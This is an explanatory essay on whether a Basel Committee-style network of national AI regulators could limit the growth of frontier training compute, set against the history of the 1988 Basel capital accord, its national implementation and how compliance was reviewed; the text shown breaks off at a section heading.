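# Could a network of national AI regulators limit AI compute growth the way the Basel Committee sets bank capital standards?

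## What would it mean for regulators to share a limit on AI compute growth?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a standing group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Since 1974 its members have met in Basel, Switzerland, to agree on minimum standards for banks, above all on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The committee cannot make law, so its members' own governments and agencies write each standard into national rules. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the standards to some degree, although most of them have no seat on the committee.

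Artificial intelligence has no equivalent of the Basel Committee. Through such a body, national AI regulators could try to agree on how fast the computing work behind the largest AI models may grow, and each could then enforce that limit at home. The case for acting together rests on competition. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem, because a country that set higher capital requirements than its neighbours put its own banks at a disadvantage abroad.

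### Training compute

Developers make a model such as a chatbot by running a learning algorithm over vast amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second.

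Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or a 5 followed by 26 zeros. Newer models may have used more compute. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice as much as Grok 4.

These totals depend on what one counts. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The same model can therefore have two different totals, so a committee would have to choose a counting rule before it could set a meaningful limit.

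### Why compute is a candidate for regulation

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for governing AI through compute. Large training runs need big data centres that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a government can deny someone access to them much more easily than to data, algorithms or finished models, which can be copied. Computing operations can be counted. And only a few companies can carry out certain steps in making advanced chips. The paper also lists changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute governance, though its contributors disagree about which of the listed uses would be desirable.

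A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, according to an Epoch AI researcher in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Few companies own that many. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. A network of regulators could therefore cover most of the hardware with very few members, provided that they included the United States and China.

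However, the companies that own AI compute are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI developers, so a regulator that supervised only the leading laboratories would miss much of it. Outsiders also have to rely largely on estimates for now, although Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that AI companies know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish it right away.

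Lawmakers have so far used compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties, such as reporting and evaluation. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties when a model exceeds a certain number of operations, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. Both still let the developer train the model. A limit on growth would forbid the training run, which would require far better measurement and far stronger legal authority.

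### The growth factor

Frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% range: 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI puts the growth at 4.4-fold a year. Most of the growth in frontier compute comes from spending. The cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys rises about 1.5-fold, and multiplying the two gives slightly more than 5-fold growth.

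A limit on growth needs two numbers, a starting cap and a growth factor g, by which the cap is multiplied each year:

cap(t) = cap(0) × g^t

Here t is the number of years since the start, and cap(t) is the largest training run that the rules permit at time t. The table shows what the cap would be after three years under several growth factors if regulators started from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Growth factor g | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Largest run after three years |
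|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An illustrative limit | 12 months | 8-fold | 4×10^27 FLOP |
| 2.5 | Current growth in quarterly AI chip sales | 9 months | about 16-fold | 7.8×10^27 FLOP |
| 4.5 | Middle of the 4 to 5 range for 2010 to 2024 in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* | 5.5 months | about 91-fold | 4.6×10^28 FLOP |
| 5 | Epoch AI's current trend | 5.2 months | 125-fold | 6.3×10^28 FLOP |

Some writers express growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year means growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

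With g at 2, the largest permitted run after three years would be about a sixteenth of what the present trend would produce. That trend may not last, since training runs cannot forever outgrow the chip supply shown in the sales row. Leading laboratories have outpaced it so far partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and Epoch AI expects that their growth could slow once that share is large. However, the institute's dashboard describes the trends as set to continue through 2030. If growth fell to 2.5 on its own, a limit of 2 would hold developers back much less than the bottom row shows.

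The starting cap matters too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, many of them far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier. A cap of 5×10^26 FLOP would have stopped none of them. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because dangerous training might soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. That is a fair reading and weakens the point somewhat, but a committee that took the largest known run as its starting cap would still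 give some of the leading developers years of room.

### Soft law and regulator networks

Governments that want to bind one another usually sign a treaty. Legislatures ratify it, and a state that breaks it violates international law. Soft law is an agreed standard meant to guide states without legally binding them. A state that departs from it may face complaints and some loss of reputation, but no court can order it to comply. Officials can adopt or change such a standard without waiting for ratification.

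Much soft law comes from regulator networks, in which officials of national agencies deal directly with their foreign counterparts, without a treaty. The Basel Committee is the best-known example. *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators Avoid the Next Grok Scandal* (Bennett, 2026) says supervisors benefit from it because a bank that operates in many countries cannot play one regulator off against another.

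The word "soft" applies only between countries. Once a national authority has put a Basel standard into its own rules, a bank in that country must obey it like any other regulation. A compute limit on this model would work in four steps:

1. **The committee agrees a number.** For compute this means a starting cap, a growth factor and a rule for counting operations.
2. **National authorities make it law.** Each one needs a statute that lets it forbid a training run, or has to obtain one.
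3. **Supervisors check firms.** They examine a planned run before it starts and the records afterwards.
4. **The committee revises the number.** If it changes the growth factor to h in year s, the cap from then on is cap(s) × h^(t−s).

With the figures above, the cap reaches 2×10^27 FLOP after two years of doubling. If the committee then lowers the growth factor to 1.5, the third year's cap is 3×10^27 FLOP instead of 4×10^27. The cap still rises, so no developer has to scale back.

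The second step is more delicate because a country could delay its law. If its developers continued at 5-fold a year while everyone else kept to 2-fold, its largest run would be 2.5 times the size of the largest run allowed elsewhere after one year, and almost 16 times the size after three. Delay matters less in banking, partly because a capital ratio (a bank's loss-absorbing funds divided by its risk-weighted assets) allows a bank to grow as long as its funds keep up. A compute cap has no similar allowance, so countries that comply have more reason to watch those that don't.

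### Who has compared Basel with AI governance

Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, also made the comparison. In January 2024 he told the Financial Times that AI needed a coordinated global response. He thought governments could draw to some extent on the experience of financial regulators, Fortune reported. He endorsed cooperation in general but did not propose a committee or a numerical limit.

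Bennett, who once ran international online safety at the British communications regulator Ofcom, offers a more developed design, but for online safety rather than compute. He wrote after xAI's Grok chatbot had caused a scandal over sexualised images and regulators had done little to coordinate their response. His proposal would leave national laws as they are, but regulators would align what they expect of companies, such as how and when to assess risks. They would also share intelligence, because he thinks common expectations alone would achieve little. An informal Global Online Safety Regulators Network already exists and could take this on. Aligning procedures is easier than agreeing on a limit to compute growth, though, because it doesn't require any country to hold back its own companies.

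Rosenbacke and colleagues focus more on the bank supervisor than on the Basel Committee, which they mention briefly as the body that sets common standards while supervision remains national. They do not ask anyone to slow down, but they want an independent team inside each frontier laboratory, paid from a pooled fund, with authority to halt certain actions, including training runs above a stated compute threshold. They expect this arrangement to start as a contract and later become law, and they cite the New York clearing house, which examined and sometimes expelled its member banks before the United States had a central bank.

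The closest match is Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, who translates six tools from Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, into rules for AI that laboratories use internally. One of the central measures is "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. A measures how autonomously the model can act, and R measures how many systems and users it can reach. Both are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme system in the sector. If C doubles while A and R stay the same, ECAR doubles, and the laboratory must do more safety testing, undergo more independent audits and accept tighter controls on deployment. Requirements also tighten for the whole sector when ECAR at the leading laboratories rises quickly. National coordinators would apply these requirements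 under what Mehta calls "soft harmonisation", with baseline standards set internationally. Agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would be enough to deter much of the shopping around for lax rules.

Mehta's scheme makes fast scaling more expensive but sets no ceiling, so a laboratory that can pay for the extra testing may keep scaling. Mehta also concedes that AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years, and that AI has no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending if the safeguards fail.

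No published proposal appears to apply the Basel procedure to the growth of training compute. Existing proposals to slow AI down use other instruments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want an agreement between states that halts dangerous advances. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with domestic law that regulates how companies divide their compute, for instance by requiring at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. This would reduce the compute available for training without capping any single run.

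In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" tied to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would commit individually not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone, and no regulator would enforce the commitment. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

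## How did bank supervisors agree on a common capital standard?

The Basel Committee agreed on a common capital requirement in July 1988, after a debt crisis and a private deal between two of its members made the others move faster. The members were not seeking such a requirement when the committee first met in February 1975.

### Herstatt and the Concordats

Bankhaus Herstatt, a small West German bank, collapsed in June 1974 after losing heavily on exchange-rate speculation. Banks abroad that had already paid their side of a currency trade with Herstatt did not receive the other side. *Bank regulation and supervision*, a lecture by three members of the Basel Committee's staff (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025), says that much of the trading behind the losses had gone through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. Franklin National Bank in New York failed the same year.

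That September the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of eleven rich countries, decided to set up a standing committee of supervisors. The committee covered those eleven countries and Luxembourg, and met three or four times a year at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, found that about half the delegates came from bank supervision and half from the foreign exchange departments of central banks. Although they held real authority at home, in Basel they acted as experts working for the governors.

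In public the governors spoke mainly of exchanging information. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* quotes the notes that George Blunden of the Bank of England, the first chairman, wrote for the opening meeting. He was more direct, writing that the main objective was to help ensure that banks were solvent (with assets worth more than their debts) and liquid (able to pay what falls due).

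The committee first addressed the kind of gap that Herstatt had exposed, in which a bank's foreign office could be missed by both the supervisor of the country where it operated (the host) and the supervisor of the parent bank (the home authority). In 1975 the committee issued a paper, soon known as the Concordat, that divided responsibility between them. Home supervisors were responsible for the solvency of foreign branches, which are legally part of the parent bank. Host supervisors were mainly responsible for the solvency of subsidiaries, which are separate companies, and for the liquidity of both branches and subsidiaries. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the aim was that no banking establishment should escape supervision and that supervision should be adequate everywhere.

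The failure of Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 showed that gaps in supervision remained, because the group included a holding company in Luxembourg and a subsidiary in Panama as well as its Italian business. The committee revised the Concordat in May 1983 so that home supervisors also shared responsibility for the solvency of subsidiaries.

Neither version set any amount of capital. But supervisors responsible for a whole banking group have to add up the capital of its parts, and simple addition can count the same money twice. In an example from Esho and colleagues, a parent bank has 20 of shareholders' funds and invests 10 of it in a subsidiary's shares. The two balance sheets then show 20 and 10, for an apparent total of 30. The group really has only 20, because if the subsidiary loses its 10, the parent's shares in it become worthless and the parent loses the same 10. In 1978 the committee recommended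 that supervisors use consolidated accounts, which remove the double count. Consolidation also removed the incentive to put a subsidiary wherever capital rules were loosest.

A consolidated figure was still hard to interpret because each country defined capital in its own way. The first papers the committee circulated were about these national rules, according to *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011). Continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio. Members also disagreed about subordinated debt, meaning bonds whose holders are repaid after depositors. Germany did not count it as capital, whereas Luxembourg allowed up to 50%. The committee described these differences but did not try to decide which practice was best.

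By 1980 an advisory committee in the European Economic Community had devised a capital ratio that weighted assets at 0, 20 or 100% according to risk. The ratio had no required minimum, and supervisors used it only to compare banks. Several committee members also sat on the Basel Committee, so they knew an early version of the later risk weights years before any bank had to meet an international minimum. AI regulators could also start by measuring training compute under a common rule before any cap takes effect.

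### The debt crisis and the US law of 1983

In 1982 several Latin American governments could no longer make the payments on their debts. Large international banks had lent them so much that the banks' solvency came into doubt. Committee members, with the governors' backing, decided to stop capital standards in their countries from eroding and to work towards a common way of measuring capital.

The next year the US Congress debated whether to raise the country's contribution to the International Monetary Fund, and in return it demanded a review of capital requirements for large American banks. Lawmakers feared that tougher rules would put those banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones, so they also asked for capital requirements to become more similar across countries. Japanese banks in particular operated with much less capital than their American competitors, and Japan and the United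 States were already in a trade conflict.

The resulting law, the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, also settled a domestic problem. A federal appeals court had just overruled a finding by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, that one bank's capital was unsafe. *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy* (2022), by Tufts and Moloney of the OCC, describes that ruling as a significant setback to the regulators' authority. The Act required each banking agency to make banks hold adequate capital and gave it explicit power to set minimum levels. The OCC's 1985 rule required banks to hold capital equal to at least 6% of their total assets, including "primary" capital, the stronger kind, equal to at least 5.5% of total assets.

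These ratios took no account of risk. A bank needed as much capital to hold US Treasury bonds as to lend the same amount to a struggling company. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested a similar unweighted ratio of 5% to the other governors in Basel, who rejected it. The committee continued the groundwork by measuring the capital of large international banks under several definitions. Drach points out that the governors briefed their delegates at home and put considerable pressure on this exercise, although several writers hold that they intervened little in the committee's affairs, partly because supervision was so esoteric.

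### Washington and London go first

American regulators soon moved away from the plain ratio. The acting head of the OCC told Congress in 1985 that the new rule was an interim step and that his staff were already working on standards that would account for differences in risk. The Bank of England had by then calculated a risk-weighted ratio for years.

After three months of talks, the UK and the US published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. Officials announced it in the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) and said they hoped Japan and the rest of the G10 would follow. The proposal had five risk weights, from 0 to 100%, but did not yet give a number for the minimum. The two sides promised to publish one and also planned to give each bank its own confidential minimum, which for most banks would be significantly higher than the published one.

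The text of the deal, the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), limited primary capital to what could absorb losses while the bank stayed in business. This excluded subordinated debt with a fixed maturity and unrealised gains on a bank's long-term investments, although supervisors would still take some account of both. Even two countries could not agree on everything, and Britain gave loans to its local authorities a weight of 25% while the United States gave loans to its own a weight of 50%.

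The United States and Britain negotiated outside the Basel Committee, although the Bank of England acknowledged that their proposal drew on two years of the committee's work. They then held confidential talks with the Bank of Japan, and Japan joined the agreement later in 1987. The three countries offered their scheme to the committee as a starting point. The other nine members now faced a system that the three had already agreed on, and the talks sped up sharply.

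In December 1987 the Basel Committee agreed on a draft, *Proposals for International Convergence of capital measurement and standards*. It consulted banks throughout the G10, sent the paper to supervisors worldwide and made some changes. In July 1988 the governors endorsed the final text, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, which bankers later called Basel I.

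### What Basel I required

The central rule fits on one line:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Capital is the funding that takes losses before depositors do. If a borrower fails to repay a loan of 5, the bank's assets shrink by 5 and so does the shareholders' stake, but the bank still owes its depositors as much as before. Basel I sorted capital into two tiers. Tier 1 consists of shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, which are mostly profits that the bank has kept. It has to make up at least half of the total, or 4% of risk-weighted assets. Tier 2 admits weaker forms:

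- **Undisclosed reserves.** These are retained profits that do not appear in the published accounts, if the national supervisor accepts them.
- **Revaluation reserves.** They include 45% of the unrealised gains on shares that a bank has held for a long time.
- **General provisions.** A bank sets this money aside for losses it cannot yet identify. Unless members agreed on a tighter definition, it could count for no more than 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, or exceptionally 2%.
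- **Hybrid instruments.** Perpetual debt is an example, provided that it can absorb losses while the bank keeps trading.
- **Subordinated debt with a fixed term.** The original term has to exceed five years, and the amount cannot exceed half of Tier 1. In its last five years the debt counts for 20% less each year.

A bank also had to subtract goodwill from Tier 1. Goodwill is the amount a company pays for another business above the value of that business's net assets, and it is worth little in a crisis.

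The denominator of the ratio, risk-weighted assets, is the sum of the bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its riskiness. The committee used only five weights (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%) and admitted that they were broad-brush. It preferred them to an unweighted ratio because they made banks in different countries easier to compare and did not penalize a bank for holding safe assets. The weights depend mostly on who owes the money. Claims on governments and banks from the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, get low weights, and claims on private companies all get 100%, however creditworthy the company is.

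Take a bank with 100 in each of four kinds of asset:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Claims on OECD banks | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| OECD government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 | 13.6 |

The bank needs 13.6 of capital, including at least 6.8 of Tier 1. If it sold the government bonds and lent the money to companies, its total assets would still be 400, but its requirement would rise to 21.6. If it instead kept the assets in the table but had only 12 of capital, its ratio would be 12 ÷ 170, or about 7.1%. It could comply by raising another 1.6 of capital or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to 150, for instance by replacing 20 of company loans with government bonds.

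Basel I also covered promises that do not appear on a balance sheet, such as guarantees and unused credit lines. A bank multiplied the amount promised by a conversion factor, then applied the usual risk weight for the customer. The factor for a guarantee that stood in for a loan was 100%. For an unused credit line of more than a year it was 50%, so a line of 100 to a company added 50 of risk-weighted assets and required 4 of capital. For a line of a year or less the factor was zero, so the bank needed no capital for it.

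The standard dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the danger that a borrower does not repay. The committee left other risks, such as losses from changes in interest rates, for further study. It wrote the rules for internationally active banks, counting each bank together with its subsidiaries, and left each country free to set higher requirements.

Banks had about four and a half years to adjust. At first there was no formal minimum, but banks below the future standard were not supposed to let their capital fall. An interim minimum of 7.25% took effect at the end of 1990, or about 12.3 of capital for the bank in the table. The definitions also tightened. Banks could initially meet up to a quarter of the core requirement with weaker Tier 2 items, then up to a tenth from the end of 1990, and none from the end of 1992, when the full 8% minimum took effect. In September 1993 the committee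 confirmed that G10 banks with substantial international business were meeting the minimum.

### Where the 8% came from

The accord gives no calculation for the 8% figure. The committee explained only that it had chosen the figure based on consultations and preliminary testing, and that the figure should secure sound and consistent ratios over time. Goodhart, whose history draws on the committee's archives and interviews with its members, thinks the number "emerged naturally" because most banks already had ratios between 7% and 10%.

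Drach's archival research, as summarised in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, shows more bargaining. Capital targets suggested within the committee were 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. In the committee's own tests, French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion. British and American banks could reach them only if subordinated debt counted as capital, and Swiss banks had little to worry about.

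The two accounts are compatible. Existing ratios narrowed the choice, and the members then settled near the lower end of the range. Some banks still had to raise capital to meet the standard. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on compute growth slightly below what the main developers already expect. Regulators could probably agree on that fairly easily, but it would slow frontier developers only a little.

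The strictness of a capital standard also depends on the definitions behind the headline number. Volcker's 5% was lower than Basel I's 8%, but it applied to all assets without weights. The bank in the table would have needed 20 of capital under Volcker's ratio but only 13.6 under Basel I.

### The concessions

The definitions changed a good deal between the joint proposal and the final accord:

| Item | US-UK proposal, January 1987 | Basel I, July 1988 |
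|---|---|---|
| Subordinated debt with a fixed term | Outside primary capital | In Tier 2, up to half of Tier 1 |
| Unrealised gains on shares | Outside primary capital | 45% may count in Tier 2 |
| Bank's claims on other banks, over one year | 100% weight | 20% for OECD banks, 100% for others |
| Bonds of the bank's own government, over one year | 25% weight | 0%, or a low weight if the national authority prefers |
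| Home mortgages | 100% weight | 50% weight |
| Minimum ratio | To follow | 8%, at least half of it Tier 1 |

Every change except the one in the last row made a given ratio easier to reach. The comparison is not exact, because the joint proposal concentrated on primary capital and Basel I set a minimum for both tiers together. Still, Basel I kept the strictest part of the 1987 definition only in its 4% minimum for Tier 1.

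Tier 2 accommodated national differences over what counted as capital. The British regarded subordinated debt as comparable to equity, US agencies disagreed among themselves about it, and Switzerland had let banks count hidden reserves since 1961. The clause on unrealised gains mattered most to Japanese banks, which held large blocks of company shares on their books at the purchase price. If a bank had bought shares for 100 and they were now worth 300, it could count 90 of the 200 gain as Tier 2 capital, because the committee deducted 55% to allow for market swings and the tax due on a sale. The committee refused to extend this to hidden gains on banks' premises, although countries that formally revalued buildings in the accounts could count the result.

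The European Community's position prevailed in a dispute over how to weight foreign claims for risk. The committee had asked banks whether foreign claims should carry higher weights than domestic ones, or whether claims on a defined group of creditworthy countries should get low weights. Seven of the G10 countries belonged to the Community, which was committed to treating claims on all its members' governments and banks alike, so a split between domestic and foreign claims would have worked differently inside the Community than outside it. Banks also overwhelmingly preferred a defined group, and the committee chose the members of the OECD, plus a few countries with special lending arrangements with the International Monetary Fund.

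Where members could not agree, the committee often let each country choose. National authorities could leave out any element of Tier 2. They could also pick a risk weight between 0 and 50% for their own regional and local governments, and choose between two methods of measuring the risk in currency and interest rate contracts. One member wanted the lower mortgage weight to cover other loans secured on property, but the committee did not agree. Another maintained that only core capital should count and said it would keep pressing for a change. The committee recorded both objections in footnotes without naming the countries. It expected the differences in risk weights to have a negligible effect on banks' overall ratios, and promised to monitor how each country applied the rules.

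## How does a standard with no legal force become national law?

The governors endorsed Basel I in July 1988, but each of the twelve countries still had to change its own rules before its banks were required to hold more capital. Every later standard has also had to be written into national rules, and countries have often altered the text in the process.

### From draft to endorsement

The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the committee has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions "do not have legal force". The charter is not a treaty. The committee is also not an international organisation and has no legal personality, according to the scholarly chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*.

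Members still promise to put the standards into their domestic rules by a date the committee sets, to let the committee review those rules, and not to promote solely their national interests. The standards are minimums, so a member may be stricter. A member that must depart from the text should get as close as possible to the same outcome.

Working groups of experts from the members' own staff do much of the technical work. The committee then publishes a draft and invites comments from anyone, normally for 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment. This consultation is mandatory for standards, and the committee generally publishes the comments it receives. The committee generally meets three times a year and decides by consensus, though its charter doesn't define consensus or provide for a vote. For major decisions it also seeks the endorsement of the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision,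 made up of central bank governors and the heads of supervisory agencies outside central banks. In 1988 the G10 governors gave this endorsement.

Because the Committee does not vote on drafts, a member that dislikes one can hold it up until the others give way or grant an exception. Talks on the last part of Basel III, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis, ran almost a year past their deadline, largely because some European members objected to a minimum for the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models. The members agreed on the level of that minimum in December 2017.

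The Basel Committee's charter expects each representative to have the authority to commit his or her institution, but a supervisory agency cannot commit its parliament. According to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), the committee encouraged members to use whatever authority they had to enact and enforce its guidelines. How much of a Basel agreement takes effect domestically therefore depends heavily on how much power the legislature has already given the agency. The United States and the European Union differ sharply on this.

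### The American route

Three US agencies write capital rules: the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. All three sit on the Basel Committee. Because the 1983 lending act gave them explicit power to set minimum capital levels, they do not need a new statute for each Basel standard.

US bank regulators must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when they adopt a Basel standard. They publish a proposed rule with their reasons and take public comments. They must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain the final rule. A bank that thinks the regulators ignored evidence or exceeded their powers can sue, and a court can strike the rule down. Congress can also cancel a new rule by joint resolution, subject to the president's veto.

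Domestic politics can affect how the United States adopts a Basel standard. The president nominates the heads of the banking agencies and the Senate confirms them, so an election can change who is in charge between the draft and the final rule. Banks can use the comment period to put objections on record for a later lawsuit. Congress can also pass a law that contradicts the Basel text, as it did in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act required the agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The Basel rules for securitisations (pools of loans repackaged as tradable securities) relied on those ratings, so the agencies had to write their own formula.

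### The European route

In the EU, the European Commission drafts a law. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers can each amend it, and both must pass the same text. To implement Basel III, they passed the Capital Requirements Regulation and a directive in 2013. A regulation binds banks in every member state directly, whereas each state has to write a directive into its own law. The European Banking Authority then drafts technical standards that fill in the details, and the Commission adopts them.

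The supervisors who negotiated in Basel have no vote in the European Parliament or the Council, and in 2013 EU lawmakers changed the deal in ways that suited European borrowers. They multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 0.7619, so a loan of 100 with a 100% risk weight needs about 6.1 of capital instead of 8. The figure comes from dividing 8 by 10.5, because Basel III had added a buffer of 2.5 percentage points to the 8% minimum and the lawmakers wanted to cancel its effect on these loans. They also exempted banks' derivatives with many non-financial companies, pension funds and governments from the new credit valuation adjustment charge, which covers losses a bank takes when the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy.

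The amended text is hard to correct. Fitch, a credit rating agency, said that removing all the major departures from Basel would mean changing the regulation itself (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014).

A compute limit would face the same difficulty. If AI officials agreed on a growth factor of 2, a legislature following the European route could write 2.5 into its law, or exempt models built for science or defence, before the limit applied to any developer. An agency already empowered by statute could adopt the agreed number faster and more exactly, but it would still have to defend the number in court, and a new government could replace the officials who had agreed to it.

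### Grading the members

The committee cannot punish a member that departs from a standard, so it publishes how far the member has departed. Since 2012, teams of reviewers from its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme have compared each member's rules with the Basel text. They grade every component on a four-step scale and then give an overall grade.

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published its reports on the EU and the United States. The EU figures below come from its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), and the US figures from Mondaq's *The Basel Committee issues report assessing the US implementation*.

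| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU received the lowest grade, non-compliant, for its rules on counterparty risk in derivatives because of the exemption from the credit valuation adjustment. It was graded materially non-compliant on the approach that lets banks use their own models of credit risk, mainly because of how it treated loans to small businesses, larger companies and governments. The committee welcomed a provision that would, over time, limit banks' use of standard risk weights for government debt.

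The two weak American components were securitisation and the standardised method for market risk, the danger of losses on assets a bank trades. The American total is 13 rather than 14, presumably because, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow noted, the United States had adopted only the most advanced method for operational risk and left out the simpler ones. (Operational risk is the danger of losses from failures such as fraud or broken systems.)

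The Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) welcomed the reviews but defended the European rules, stressing that the EU applied a single rule book, based on standards for large international banks, to all of its 8,000 banks. This explains why lawmakers wanted to soften the rules, but it is a weak answer to the grade, because the review concerns the rules for internationally active banks, and the largest European banks got the same exemptions as the small ones. One member of the European Parliament was blunter, describing the committee in a news report carried by Lincoln Daily News as "working without legitimacy".

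Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* observed that, apart from the EU and the United States, every member the committee had reviewed by then was compliant, including Singapore, China, Brazil and Canada. But the EU and the United States were home to 22 of the world's 30 most systemically important banks, the ones whose failure would do the most damage abroad. The EU had 14 and the United States had eight, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014).

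The committee reported that many of the jurisdictions it had assessed had amended their rules as a result of peer review. Peer review had less effect on the EU, which received a preliminary assessment in 2012, before the Parliament and the Council passed the regulation. When they revised it in 2024, they kept both the small-business discount and the main derivatives exemptions.

The reviews also only compare the texts of rules. They don't assess how strictly supervisors apply those rules or whether any bank has enough capital. A similar review for compute could show that a country had written the agreed cap into law, but not that its developers were obeying it, which is harder to see and probably matters more.

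### Pressure from lenders, markets and host countries

Since 1999, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have also examined countries' financial systems under a joint programme. They assess bank supervision against the Basel Committee's Core Principles, which call for capital requirements at least as strict as the applicable Basel standard for internationally active banks. A country can still do well without adopting the latest accord. The IMF makes the examinations compulsory for countries with the most important financial sectors. They are voluntary elsewhere, but a government that may need a loan from either institution has a reason to take the findings seriously.

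Investors are another source of pressure. Fitch argued that full compliance with Basel would make European banks easier to compare and help restore investors' confidence in their risk-weighted assets. This argument depends on investors caring whether compliance is full or partial, and the EU's poor grade evidently didn't put enough pressure on lawmakers to make them give up their exemptions.

Host countries can act more directly, because a bank needs their permission to open a branch. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a fraudulent bank that had spread across dozens of countries without any one supervisor overseeing the whole group. Congress then passed a law that normally bars the Federal Reserve from letting a foreign bank open a branch unless it finds that the bank's home authority supervises the whole group. In 1992 the Basel Committee agreed that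 a host country could restrict or forbid a foreign bank's operations if the home country's supervision was inadequate.

US rules also favour banks from countries that follow Basel. A foreign bank that wants to own an American securities business or insurer generally has to show that it is well capitalised. If its home country has adopted capital standards consistent with Basel, it can use the ratios it already calculates at home. Otherwise it has to persuade the Federal Reserve that its capital is comparable. A supervisor in a small country can use this to persuade its own banks to accept Basel, since doing so saves them trouble abroad. Such pressure is much less effective on the United States, because few countries would want to turn away American banks.

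### Who has a seat

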